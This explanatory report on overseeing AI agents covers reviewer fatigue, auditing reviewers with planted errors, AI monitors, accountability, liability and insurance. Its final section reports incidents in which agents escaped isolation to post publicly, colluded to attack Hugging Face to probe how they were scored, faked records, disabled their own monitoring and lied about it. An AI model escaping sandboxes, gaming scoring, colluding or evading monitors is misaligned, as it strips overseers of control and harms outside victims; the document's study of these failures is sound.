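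Volunteers approved 55% of the forbidden requests when they saw a short description of the action, and 32.5% when they saw the user's original instructions and a full log. A third display used the same facts as the second but explained their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Approvals fell to 24.2%, though the difference from 32.5% could be due to chance. The second and third displays each took more than twice as long to read as the short description, and people refused slightly more legitimate requests with them. Half of the requests were forbidden, so the volunteers were probably more alert than someone who sees one bad payment in a thousand.

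Uninformative requests can also lead people to stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Software that learns from past approvals what to allow automatically could therefore permanently allow actions that a reviewer approved out of fatigue.

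People can still be useful supervisors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) cites several systems that perform better with a person steering them than alone, although this depends on the person finding the agent's mistakes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) notes, however, that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks and that research on how people supervise agents at work has barely begun.

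### What changes with experience

Usage data from Claude Code give some idea of what happens outside the laboratory. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

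Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but users who have turned off approvals can correct the agent midway only by interrupting it, so interruptions might rise even if users pay no more attention. People who disliked the agent will also have left long before their 750th session. And we cannot tell from the data how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt.

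The strategy also suits programming better than payments, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, while the payments manager may not notice a wrong transfer until the money is gone.

### How to audit the reviewer

A company can measure how well its reviewers perform. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

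A low override rate may mean that the reviewer approves everything by reflex, or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. If reviewers seldom reject correct payments, the override rate is roughly the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer catches. Very different combinations can produce the same number:

| | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
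|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 payments | 3 | 30 |
| Share of errors caught | 100% | 10% |
| Overrides per 1,000 payments | 3 | 3 |
| Errors that get through | 0 | 27 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 20 | 20 | 2 |

The company can tell the two cases apart by mixing invoices with known errors in with the real ones and measuring what share of those errors the reviewer catches. It can then divide the override rate by that share to estimate the agent's error rate. In the second column, 0.3% divided by 10% gives 3%.

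The planted errors have to resemble real ones and cover several kinds, because a reviewer may be good at spotting wrong totals and poor at spotting changed account numbers. The payment system must block payments with planted errors even if the reviewer approves them. Reviewers should know that tests take place but not when. The company also has to count how many correct payments reviewers reject, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

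A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer misses. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still be missing up to about 14% of real ones. If the supervisor sees 200 exceptions a month and the company plants four errors a month among them, the company needs five months to reach 20. Planting many more each month would be faster but might make her more alert than usual.

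Response times can reveal some problems. If a proper check takes three minutes and a reviewer approves in five seconds, she can't have compared the invoice with the order and the delivery note. But a long response time might just mean that she stepped away. On-screen activity is no better a measure. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who fixed a silent defect spent a larger share of their time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

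Unusual approval patterns also need careful interpretation. A clerk who approves far more invoices than her colleagues may be careless, working with a fraudulent supplier, or getting easier invoices. Assigning invoices at random would rule out the last explanation.

The share of errors caught also determines whether approving every payment is worth the cost. On the earlier figures, approving every payment costs 19,600 euros a month more than reviewing only exceptions, and a perfect reviewer would prevent 24,000 euros of losses. The extra checking therefore pays for itself only if the reviewer prevents about 82% of those losses. In the four experiments above, the highest overall catch rate for unflagged errors was 76%, with the best display and half of the requests forbidden.

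### Alternatives to approving each action

*Watching live.* *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's output doesn't reliably catch its errors, and that people have to assess what it does while it runs. The supervisor can hardly check each step of the invoice agent, which handles 500 invoices a day at 20 steps each, or about one step every three seconds over an eight-hour day. She can watch totals, such as the amount paid in the past hour or the number of new accounts. She would probably notice many wrong payments at once, but one forged invoice of ordinary size would not stand out.

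Reviewing a random sample of an agent's actions afterwards finds common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If ten unrelated payments go wrong in a month, a 5% sample has only a 40% chance of including any of them, and the money has already gone by the time of the review.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, though plans may also give them more to disagree with. Reviewing plans suits varied work, such as programming, better than repetitive work, such as paying invoices. A supervisor who receives nearly the same payment plan every morning may soon approve it as automatically as she approved individual payments.

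An AI monitor can check every action without getting tired. In Anthropic's experiment, its automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and performed no worse in longer sessions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade the monitor to approve an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system refers the matter to a person.

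The monitor did worse in an earlier test on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which agents had overstepped their instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic states that the monitor is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

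The monitor also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At the same rates, a monitor for the invoice agent would catch about eight of ten wrong payments a month and raise about 40 false alarms. The reviewer would have about 48 cases to check instead of 10,000. However, just one alert in six would be real, which could cause alert fatigue again. These rates come from programming tasks, so the company would have to measure its own.

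Having a person review an AI monitor's decisions may help less than hoped. In Anthropic's experiment, the monitor missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or about 5%. They caught 13.6% of all the commands, so the ones the monitor missed seem to have been harder for people too. The reviewer therefore needs information that the monitor did not have, for example from a phone call to the supplier.

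Data from real use also favour the automatic monitor over manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

A monitor can also track where data came from. Hossain and colleagues built one that records which files an agent used to make another file, so it can detect that a report contains raw invoice rows. It detected 89% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of forbidden effects that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%.

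It is uncertain how long AI monitors will stay this useful. The UK AI Security Institute's December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), finds that several properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening. A company that relies on a monitor should therefore retest it with planted errors whenever the agent's model changes.

### When staff no longer do the work

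Reviewers also need to know the job well enough to recognise a mistake. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Programming skill seems to have mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no measurable difference. People practise programming less when an agent does the work, and one regular AI user told the researchers that their coding skills were "getting rusty".

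IMDA advises organisations to make sure reviewers have the expertise to judge an agent's actions, and to train them to recognise its typical failures. The recruitment software company X0PA teaches recruiters that its agents may misread unusual career paths. Such training could help reviewers make more specific checks, which many of the programmers failed to do. But it cannot replace years of handling invoices, and a clerk who joins after the agent takes over that work may never get the experience.

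The company also loses capacity. If it halts the agent, 500 invoices a day return to the payments team, and checking them takes 25 hours of work a day. A single remaining supervisor could not keep up, however skilled she was.

One remedy is to have clerks process 200 randomly chosen invoices a month without seeing the agent's answers, as they did during shadow running. This would take ten hours, keep the clerks in practice and give the company an independent estimate of the agent's error rate. The company would still need a plan for finding more staff during a long halt.

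### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. The requirement then legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a questionable algorithm and point to the human supervisor as the safeguard. The supervisor may also take the blame for the algorithm's failures.

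Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

The usual reply is that oversight can work if organisations measure its effectiveness and improve it, and two studies offer some support for this. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first solutions, although practice may explain part of the improvement. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a better display was associated with less than half as many forbidden approvals.

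Green also asks for evidence that oversight works, so the two positions differ mainly on what should happen before anyone has that evidence. Green's position is more convincing for decisions such as denying someone welfare benefits, where the people harmed by errors did not choose the system. An invoice company that risks mostly its own money can reasonably start with a small trial and measure the results as it goes.

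Measuring how many planted errors the supervisor catches helps only if the company acts on a bad result, so it should decide in advance what share she has to catch. If it needs 82% and she catches 12 of 20 (60%), it could improve the requests she sees, move some of her checks into software or reduce the amount the agent may pay. If it changes nothing and still lists her approval as a safeguard, Green's criticism fully applies.

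## Who is accountable when an autonomous agent causes harm?

If a supervisor catches too few errors for her approval to count as a safeguard, someone else must be accountable for the payments she approves. If the agent pays without approval, there is no approver to hold accountable. The company should decide who is accountable before it deploys the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends writing legal accountability and ownership of the risk into policy.

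### Dividing the duties inside the company

IMDA gives an example of how a company could divide responsibility for agents among four groups. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and limit the agents' access to data. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent. Security teams set minimum protections and regularly attack the agent to find weaknesses. Users follow the policies, attend training and report faults. The example leaves out the risk function and internal audit, whose job is to question the other groups' decisions.

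The professional services firm PwC Singapore divides duties similarly for the report-drafting system mentioned earlier. According to IMDA's case study, the system's owner must confirm that it meets a legitimate business need and make sure that people oversee it. The technology risk team advises on tools, access rights and data sources. The development team watches for changes in the underlying model so that users don't have to. The specialists who use the drafts check them before anyone relies on them.

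This arrangement keeps the owner accountable even though other teams give advice and write the software. But it also relies on a person reading every draft, and nobody does that when an invoice agent pays without approval. The company has to give the reader's duty to someone else, for example by making the payments manager accountable for the agent's payment limits.

For the invoice agent, the division might look like this:

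| Role | Duties | Question it has to answer after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Sets the largest loss the company will accept | Should we run this agent at all? |
| Finance director | Accepts the residual risk and signs the supplier contract | Why did we think this risk was worth taking? |
| Payments manager, the named owner | Runs the process, chooses reviewers, can halt the agent and refuse updates | What happened, and what have we changed? |
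| Product team | Builds the gateway, tests each new version | Did the software work as designed? |
| Security team | Manages credentials, tests the agent with forged invoices | How did the attacker get in? |
| Risk officer | Challenges the risk scores and countersigns them | Did we underestimate the risk? |
| Internal audit | Checks the controls independently and reports to the board | Did the controls exist outside the policy document? |
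| Clerks | Review exceptions and report faults | What did we see, and whom did we tell? |

Only one person is the owner, because two owners can each assume the other is watching. The payments manager doesn't do all the work or accept all the risk, but anyone who notices a problem knows to call them. Internal audit should not help design the controls, since it would later have to judge its own work.

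### Why accountability thins out along the supply chain

Several companies may have contributed to the agent. IMDA distinguishes model developers, platform providers, tool providers, the companies that build the finished system, deployers and end users. One company can play several of these roles.

Suppose the agent reads a forged letter and changes a supplier's bank details. The model treated the letter as genuine, the platform let text from outside the company trigger a change, and the accounting tool accepted the new account number without requiring confirmation. The seller of the agent had switched on editing by default, and the invoice company left it on. The makers of the model, platform and tool, the seller, and the invoice company could each have prevented the loss, so each can truthfully say that the other four could have too. Legal scholars call this the problem of many hands.

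The companies at the start of the chain also know little about how the agent will be used. The model developer, for example, has never heard of supplier 4417. Companies at the end of the chain know little about how the agent was built, and the payments manager can't inspect how the model was trained.

Contracts can fix some of this. IMDA suggests that they cover security, performance guarantees and data protection, and that companies ask the seller for records of the agent's tool calls and a separate identity for each agent. If the seller refuses, the company can look for another product, build its own or give the agent less sensitive work. The invoice company should also ask the seller to keep its logs and help investigate incidents.

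A contract can also shift losses from one party to another. A seller might promise to cover losses from its own faults, but software contracts commonly cap such payments, often at a year's fees. If the agent costs 3,000 euros a month, the cap would be 36,000 euros. The gateway described earlier could let through 750,000 euros in payments before anyone stopped the agent. The company should at least compare these two amounts before it signs. It can negotiate a higher cap, lower its payment limits or insure the difference.

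A contract between the invoice company and the agent's seller does not bind anyone else, so a supplier that hasn't received its money can still claim it from the invoice company. The company also cannot sign away its own legal duties, and the seller's promise to cover losses is worth little if the seller goes bankrupt.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

After an accident, blame often goes to the person closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, despite having had limited control over it.

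One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had only an indirect, misleading reading of the water level. The operators concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running.

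In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds later, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots made the fatal error, but Airbus already knew about the problem with the sensors and had begun replacing them on other planes.

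A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some of the blame, as she may have been watching a television programme at the time, but she was not responsible for disabling the automatic braking.

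Blame sometimes falls on the machine instead of the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. This gives the invoice company good reason to reconstruct the payment from its logs before it names a culprit.

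Elish studies public blame, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. Still, the cases suggest that jobs should be designed so that a person answers for an outcome only if she has the authority to change it, the information to see that something is wrong, and the time to act.

The payments supervisor needs to be able to reject a payment or halt the agent without asking anyone. She also needs to see the order, the delivery note and the history of the account number, and to have time to review them. Nobody can properly check 500 payments a day, so a manager who gives her that queue should answer for what gets through. If she reviews only the exceptions, about ten a day at nine minutes each, the work takes an hour and a half, and she can fairly answer for those decisions.

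### A company answers for its chatbot

The best-known case on a company's liability for its AI system involved a small sum. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page that gave the correct policy. Moffatt bought two flights, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

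In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this as "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between what the flights cost and what they should have cost, plus interest and fees.

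The Air Canada ruling has limited reach because the tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia and its decisions do not bind other courts. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a post on Barry Sookman's blog, describes the decision as an incremental development of older law on pre-programmed tools. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for failing to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, not for every error. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not submit them, so the tribunal never decided whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline.

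The chatbot only gave information, but the reasoning seems to apply at least as well to an agent that acts. If the invoice agent emails a supplier that the company will pay early, and the supplier reasonably relies on this, the company will struggle to argue that the agent wasn't acting on its behalf.

### California bars one defence

California has put a similar idea into legislation. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, enacted by AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, cites cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

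The prohibition, which the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted", does not make anyone automatically liable. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, existing law already held people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that they could not have foreseen it, or show that someone else was partly at fault.

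Foreseeability could therefore become the main point of dispute. A developer that can't argue "the agent did it by itself" might argue instead that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. This is a different legal argument, but it relies on much the same facts, and it becomes less convincing as incidents accumulate. After the many published cases of agents following instructions hidden in documents, the seller of an invoice agent could hardly claim that a forged letter was unforeseeable.

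### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update under its control, and it cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

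These rights are strong, but they won't help a company that loses money to a forged invoice, which would have to rely on its contract or on national law. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. For example, someone whose house burns down because of a faulty heating agent could claim. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

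### Is an AI agent like a human agent?

Long before AI, lawyers and economists studied what happens when one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this work to AI and finds four problems familiar from it.

An agent usually knows more about its own work than the principal does. US law requires a human agent to tell the principal about important facts that the agent knows or should know. This duty is hard to apply to software because researchers can't reliably determine what a model "knows".

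Instructions are also incomplete. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, without saying which products it may sell or how it may advertise them. A human agent has to interpret such an order reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification.

Loyalty is a problem even if an AI agent has no interests of its own, because its developer has interests that can conflict with the user's. For example, if the invoice agent's developer also runs a payment service that charges fees, the agent might route payments through that service when a bank transfer would be cheaper.

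Delegation makes accountability harder to assign. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. An AI agent may create dozens of subagents in a minute, and it is unclear whether each should report to the agent that created it or to the user.

The comparison is less helpful for finding solutions. A company can pay a salesperson a commission or dismiss her for misconduct, but software has no interest in money or a career. Programming an agent to value its own money would create the conflict of interest that the law tries to prevent, and an agent that valued its own freedom might resist being switched off. Monitoring fails, as approval does, because the agent works too fast and some of its decisions are hard to judge even afterwards.

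Kolt adds that human agents often cause harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often cause it through incompetence. Vaid's experiments suggest that this distinction is too simple. Many of the agents cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, although they could have reported the faulty test. They had the skill to do the job properly, and they did not stand to gain as a dishonest employee would.

Kolt warns against applying to AI agents the rule that a principal's liability depends on how much control it has over its agent. Under that rule, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agent less. Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. US agency law also makes principals liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent, which Kolt sees as a useful model for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents.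 Kolt is less sure about limiting liability to foreseeable harm, because AI agents are unpredictable.

Asking who could have prevented the harm seems the better test, although it can favour suing whoever has the most money. It could also discourage large developers from building specialised agents. If courts hold an agent built for accounting to a higher standard of care than a general assistant, those developers might leave such agents to smaller companies with fewer resources for safety.

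Other scholars doubt how far the comparison can go. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues against applying agency law directly to AI agents and proposes using it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) objects that Kolt offers no concrete technical way to implement the ideals. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that such work relies on the common law of countries like the United States and England and omits other legal systems. This matters for a company that pays its invoices in euros, because most eurozone countries have civil law. The questions about authority and loyalty still apply there, but courts may answer them differently.

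### What insurance adds

A company can pay an insurer to take on some of the loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers already carry a good deal of this risk without having priced it. Most of it is covered by ordinary policies for cyber incidents, professional errors and general liability, which neither mention nor exclude AI agents. The industry calls this silent coverage.

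Silent coverage can lead to a dispute after a loss. If a policy covers losses that occur when a fraudster deceives an employee, for example, the insurer could argue that the fraudster deceived an agent instead. Some insurers now explicitly exclude AI, which is at least clear. Others have begun selling policies that expressly cover agents, though Trout and colleagues describe these as early and inconsistent. The invoice company should ask its insurer in writing whether a payment by the agent counts as a payment by the company's staff.

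Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but agents change too quickly for those to be a good guide. Trout and colleagues propose using test results and details of the agent's safeguards instead. They also suggest that insurers consider which standards a customer has been audited against, and perhaps refuse customers who meet none. Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, is a precedent. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not be enough for the invoice company's insurer, which needs to estimate how often the agent pays the wrong account.

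Losses may also occur together, which is a harder problem. Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one faulty model could cause claims from thousands of companies on the same day. They advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream model providers for now. This makes sense for the insurer, but it would leave the invoice company without cover for a failure it can do little to prevent.

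Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers, so they have a commercial interest in a larger insurance market. Their warning about unclear policies does not depend on their forecast that billions in coverage will be available by 2030.

Insurance also doesn't make an unprofitable move to greater autonomy profitable, though it can protect the company from ruin. On the earlier figures, moving to level 4 saves 15,600 euros a month after deducting the cost of small errors, but adds an expected fraud loss of 20,000 euros a month. An insurer that adds a quarter for its costs and profit would charge 25,000 euros a month, leaving the company 9,400 euros a month worse off than if it had kept approving every payment. If better controls made fraud a tenth as frequent, the monthly premium might fall to 2,500 euros, leaving the company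 13,100 euros a month better off.

### Who pays for the wrong payment?

Return to the supplier whose account number the agent changed on a Monday after reading a forged letter. By Tuesday, the bank has sent 6,000 euros to a thief. The likely outcome, though it would vary with the contract and the country, is as follows:

| Who | Likely share of the loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | Owes all of it | The company may never find the thief or the money |
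| Real supplier | None | The company still owes it 6,000 euros |
| Bank | Probably none | It paid the account that the company's system specified |
| Model developer | Probably none | It had no say in the agent's permissions and may have no contract with the company |
| Seller of the agent | Perhaps part | It depends on the seller's guarantees and the liability cap |
| Insurer | Perhaps part | It depends on the wording and on how much the company must pay first |
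| Supervisor | None | She never saw the change |
| Invoice company | Most or all | It gave the agent permission to edit the file |

The company can't avoid the bill by telling the bank it never authorised the payment, because it gave the agent the means to pay. It may have a claim against the bank if the bank failed to carry out a required check. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer to compare the payee's name with the account number. Businesses can decline this check for batches of payments, but doing so would weaken their case.

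Different facts would change the result. If the agent had paid the real supplier twice, the supplier would have to return the excess. If the thief had sent the letter from the supplier's own hacked email account, the company might argue that the supplier should share the loss. If the seller had promised that the agent would never change bank details, and an update then let it do so, the company would have a strong claim against the seller, at least up to the cap. To win, the company would need logs showing which version was running and what permissions the agent had.

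In the original case, it seems fair that the company pays, because it could have removed the permission to edit bank details, or held the new account for three days and called the supplier. But if the seller's software had offered no way to do either, the seller would have been better placed to prevent the loss and should bear more of it.

Inside the company, the payments manager has to explain what happened, because she owns the agent. If she had asked for the editing permission to be removed and the finance director had refused to pay for the change, the finance director should answer for that decision.

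## How do AI developers manage the risks of their own agents?

AI developers also deploy their own agents. Their staff use new agents for coding and experiments before customers can buy them, sometimes while the model is still in training. Developers therefore face the problems of permissions, monitoring and halting earlier than the invoice company does, and with more capable agents.

### What the safety frameworks cover

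Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model.

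This distinction seems to have left a gap. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, named Astra as the first model at the Critical level because it can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. The rule for development had not yet applied to any model when OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document for legal duties such as those in the EU AI Act, covers some internal use, but it depends on legal thresholds for computing power, which are a poor guide to how an agent behaves on a company's network.

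The table combines the oversight arrangements that *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists with each company's latest position. (The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.)

| Developer | Who reviews high-risk cases | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Threshold for AI-accelerated progress met, November 2026 |
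| Google DeepMind | Internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council | No significant speed-up in its own AI progress, October 2026 |
| OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides, a board committee oversees | Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, September 2026 |

Anthropic's threshold applies if the company observes or expects a speed-up. In its amended S-1 securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models. Google based its finding on a capability index that had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The two companies may be progressing differently, but a company that counts expected progress will also reach its threshold sooner than one that waits for measurements.

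In all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company or sit on its governing bodies. The wording of the frameworks increasingly matters outside the companies too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, point out that new laws are building the frameworks into reporting requirements. Any vague commitments in them could therefore make companies' legal duties unclear.

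### Pausing an agent and restarting it

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an early warning from its own staff's use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, it was told to post results only to the company's internal chat. The public project it was working on asked for public submissions, so the model spent an hour finding a gap in its isolated environment and then submitted its results publicly. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but outsiders had already seen it and used the method in their own work.

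OpenAI noticed such problems because it had limited and monitored the model's use. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI then restored limited access.

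OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as low-severity, including a command to end every process the agent was allowed to end on a machine. That command did no damage only because it timed out, and a stricter reviewer might have rated it by what it would have done. A small replay is also weak evidence, because a monitor that catches all of 20 replayed incidents could still miss up to about 14% of such incidents.

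A company that pauses an agent needs to know what would justify restarting it. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* reports that a literature review found no solid framework for deciding this. The usual condition is that the company has reduced the risk "to an acceptable level", which leaves open what is acceptable. Alaga and Schuett propose a higher bar for resuming than for pausing, but they don't define adequate safeguards either. The invoice company can avoid some of this vagueness by writing down its restart conditions before it first halts the agent, while nobody is under pressure to clear a backlog.

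### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its agents could exploit known software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models had reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full abilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from the internet and from one another, but some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

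The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. To pass anyway, they tried to find out from Hugging Face's systems how the automatic scoring worked. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI had not switched on such a check, so the agents' first trick would probably have worked.

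The agents knew that the attack was outside their task, but METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined in, partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". This fits Vaid's finding that agents copy a teammate's cheating, although in this case nobody planted the first cheat. About 7% of the records METR examined also contained faked entries. The fakes it found were small trials, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better fakes.

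The dates raise questions about OpenAI's governance as well as its technology:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the shared service, the first time OpenAI knows of |
| 4–5 July | The service becomes unstable and OpenAI opens a security response |
| 7–8 July | The test begins and agents set up the main message board |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face |
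| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, gives the dates of the instability and the response. OpenAI was therefore already treating the service as a security problem when it launched a large test that relied on it. It may not yet have known that agents had caused the trouble, but an unexplained fault in a safety barrier is a good reason to postpone a test of hacking skills. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended together on 12 July, so it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI stopped them. Agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after Hugging Face had shut them out.

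### Who learned of the incidents, and when

Hugging Face could defend itself because it saw the attack, but the Australian government had no such chance in another case. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

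Even if such a breach does little damage, a delay of about three months keeps the victim from closing the gap or checking whether others have used it. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, but most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). OpenAI's current policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, as 日本時事新聞 explains. This makes it harder for one manager to suppress a case, though the group is still internal.

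On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The motive matters for predicting what a model will do next, but less for the immediate fix, which is to deny agents permission to change the systems that monitor them.

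Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that models reached real organisations' systems during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI has published more about its incidents than most companies, so counting published incidents would be a poor way to rank developers by safety.

### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. In September, it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

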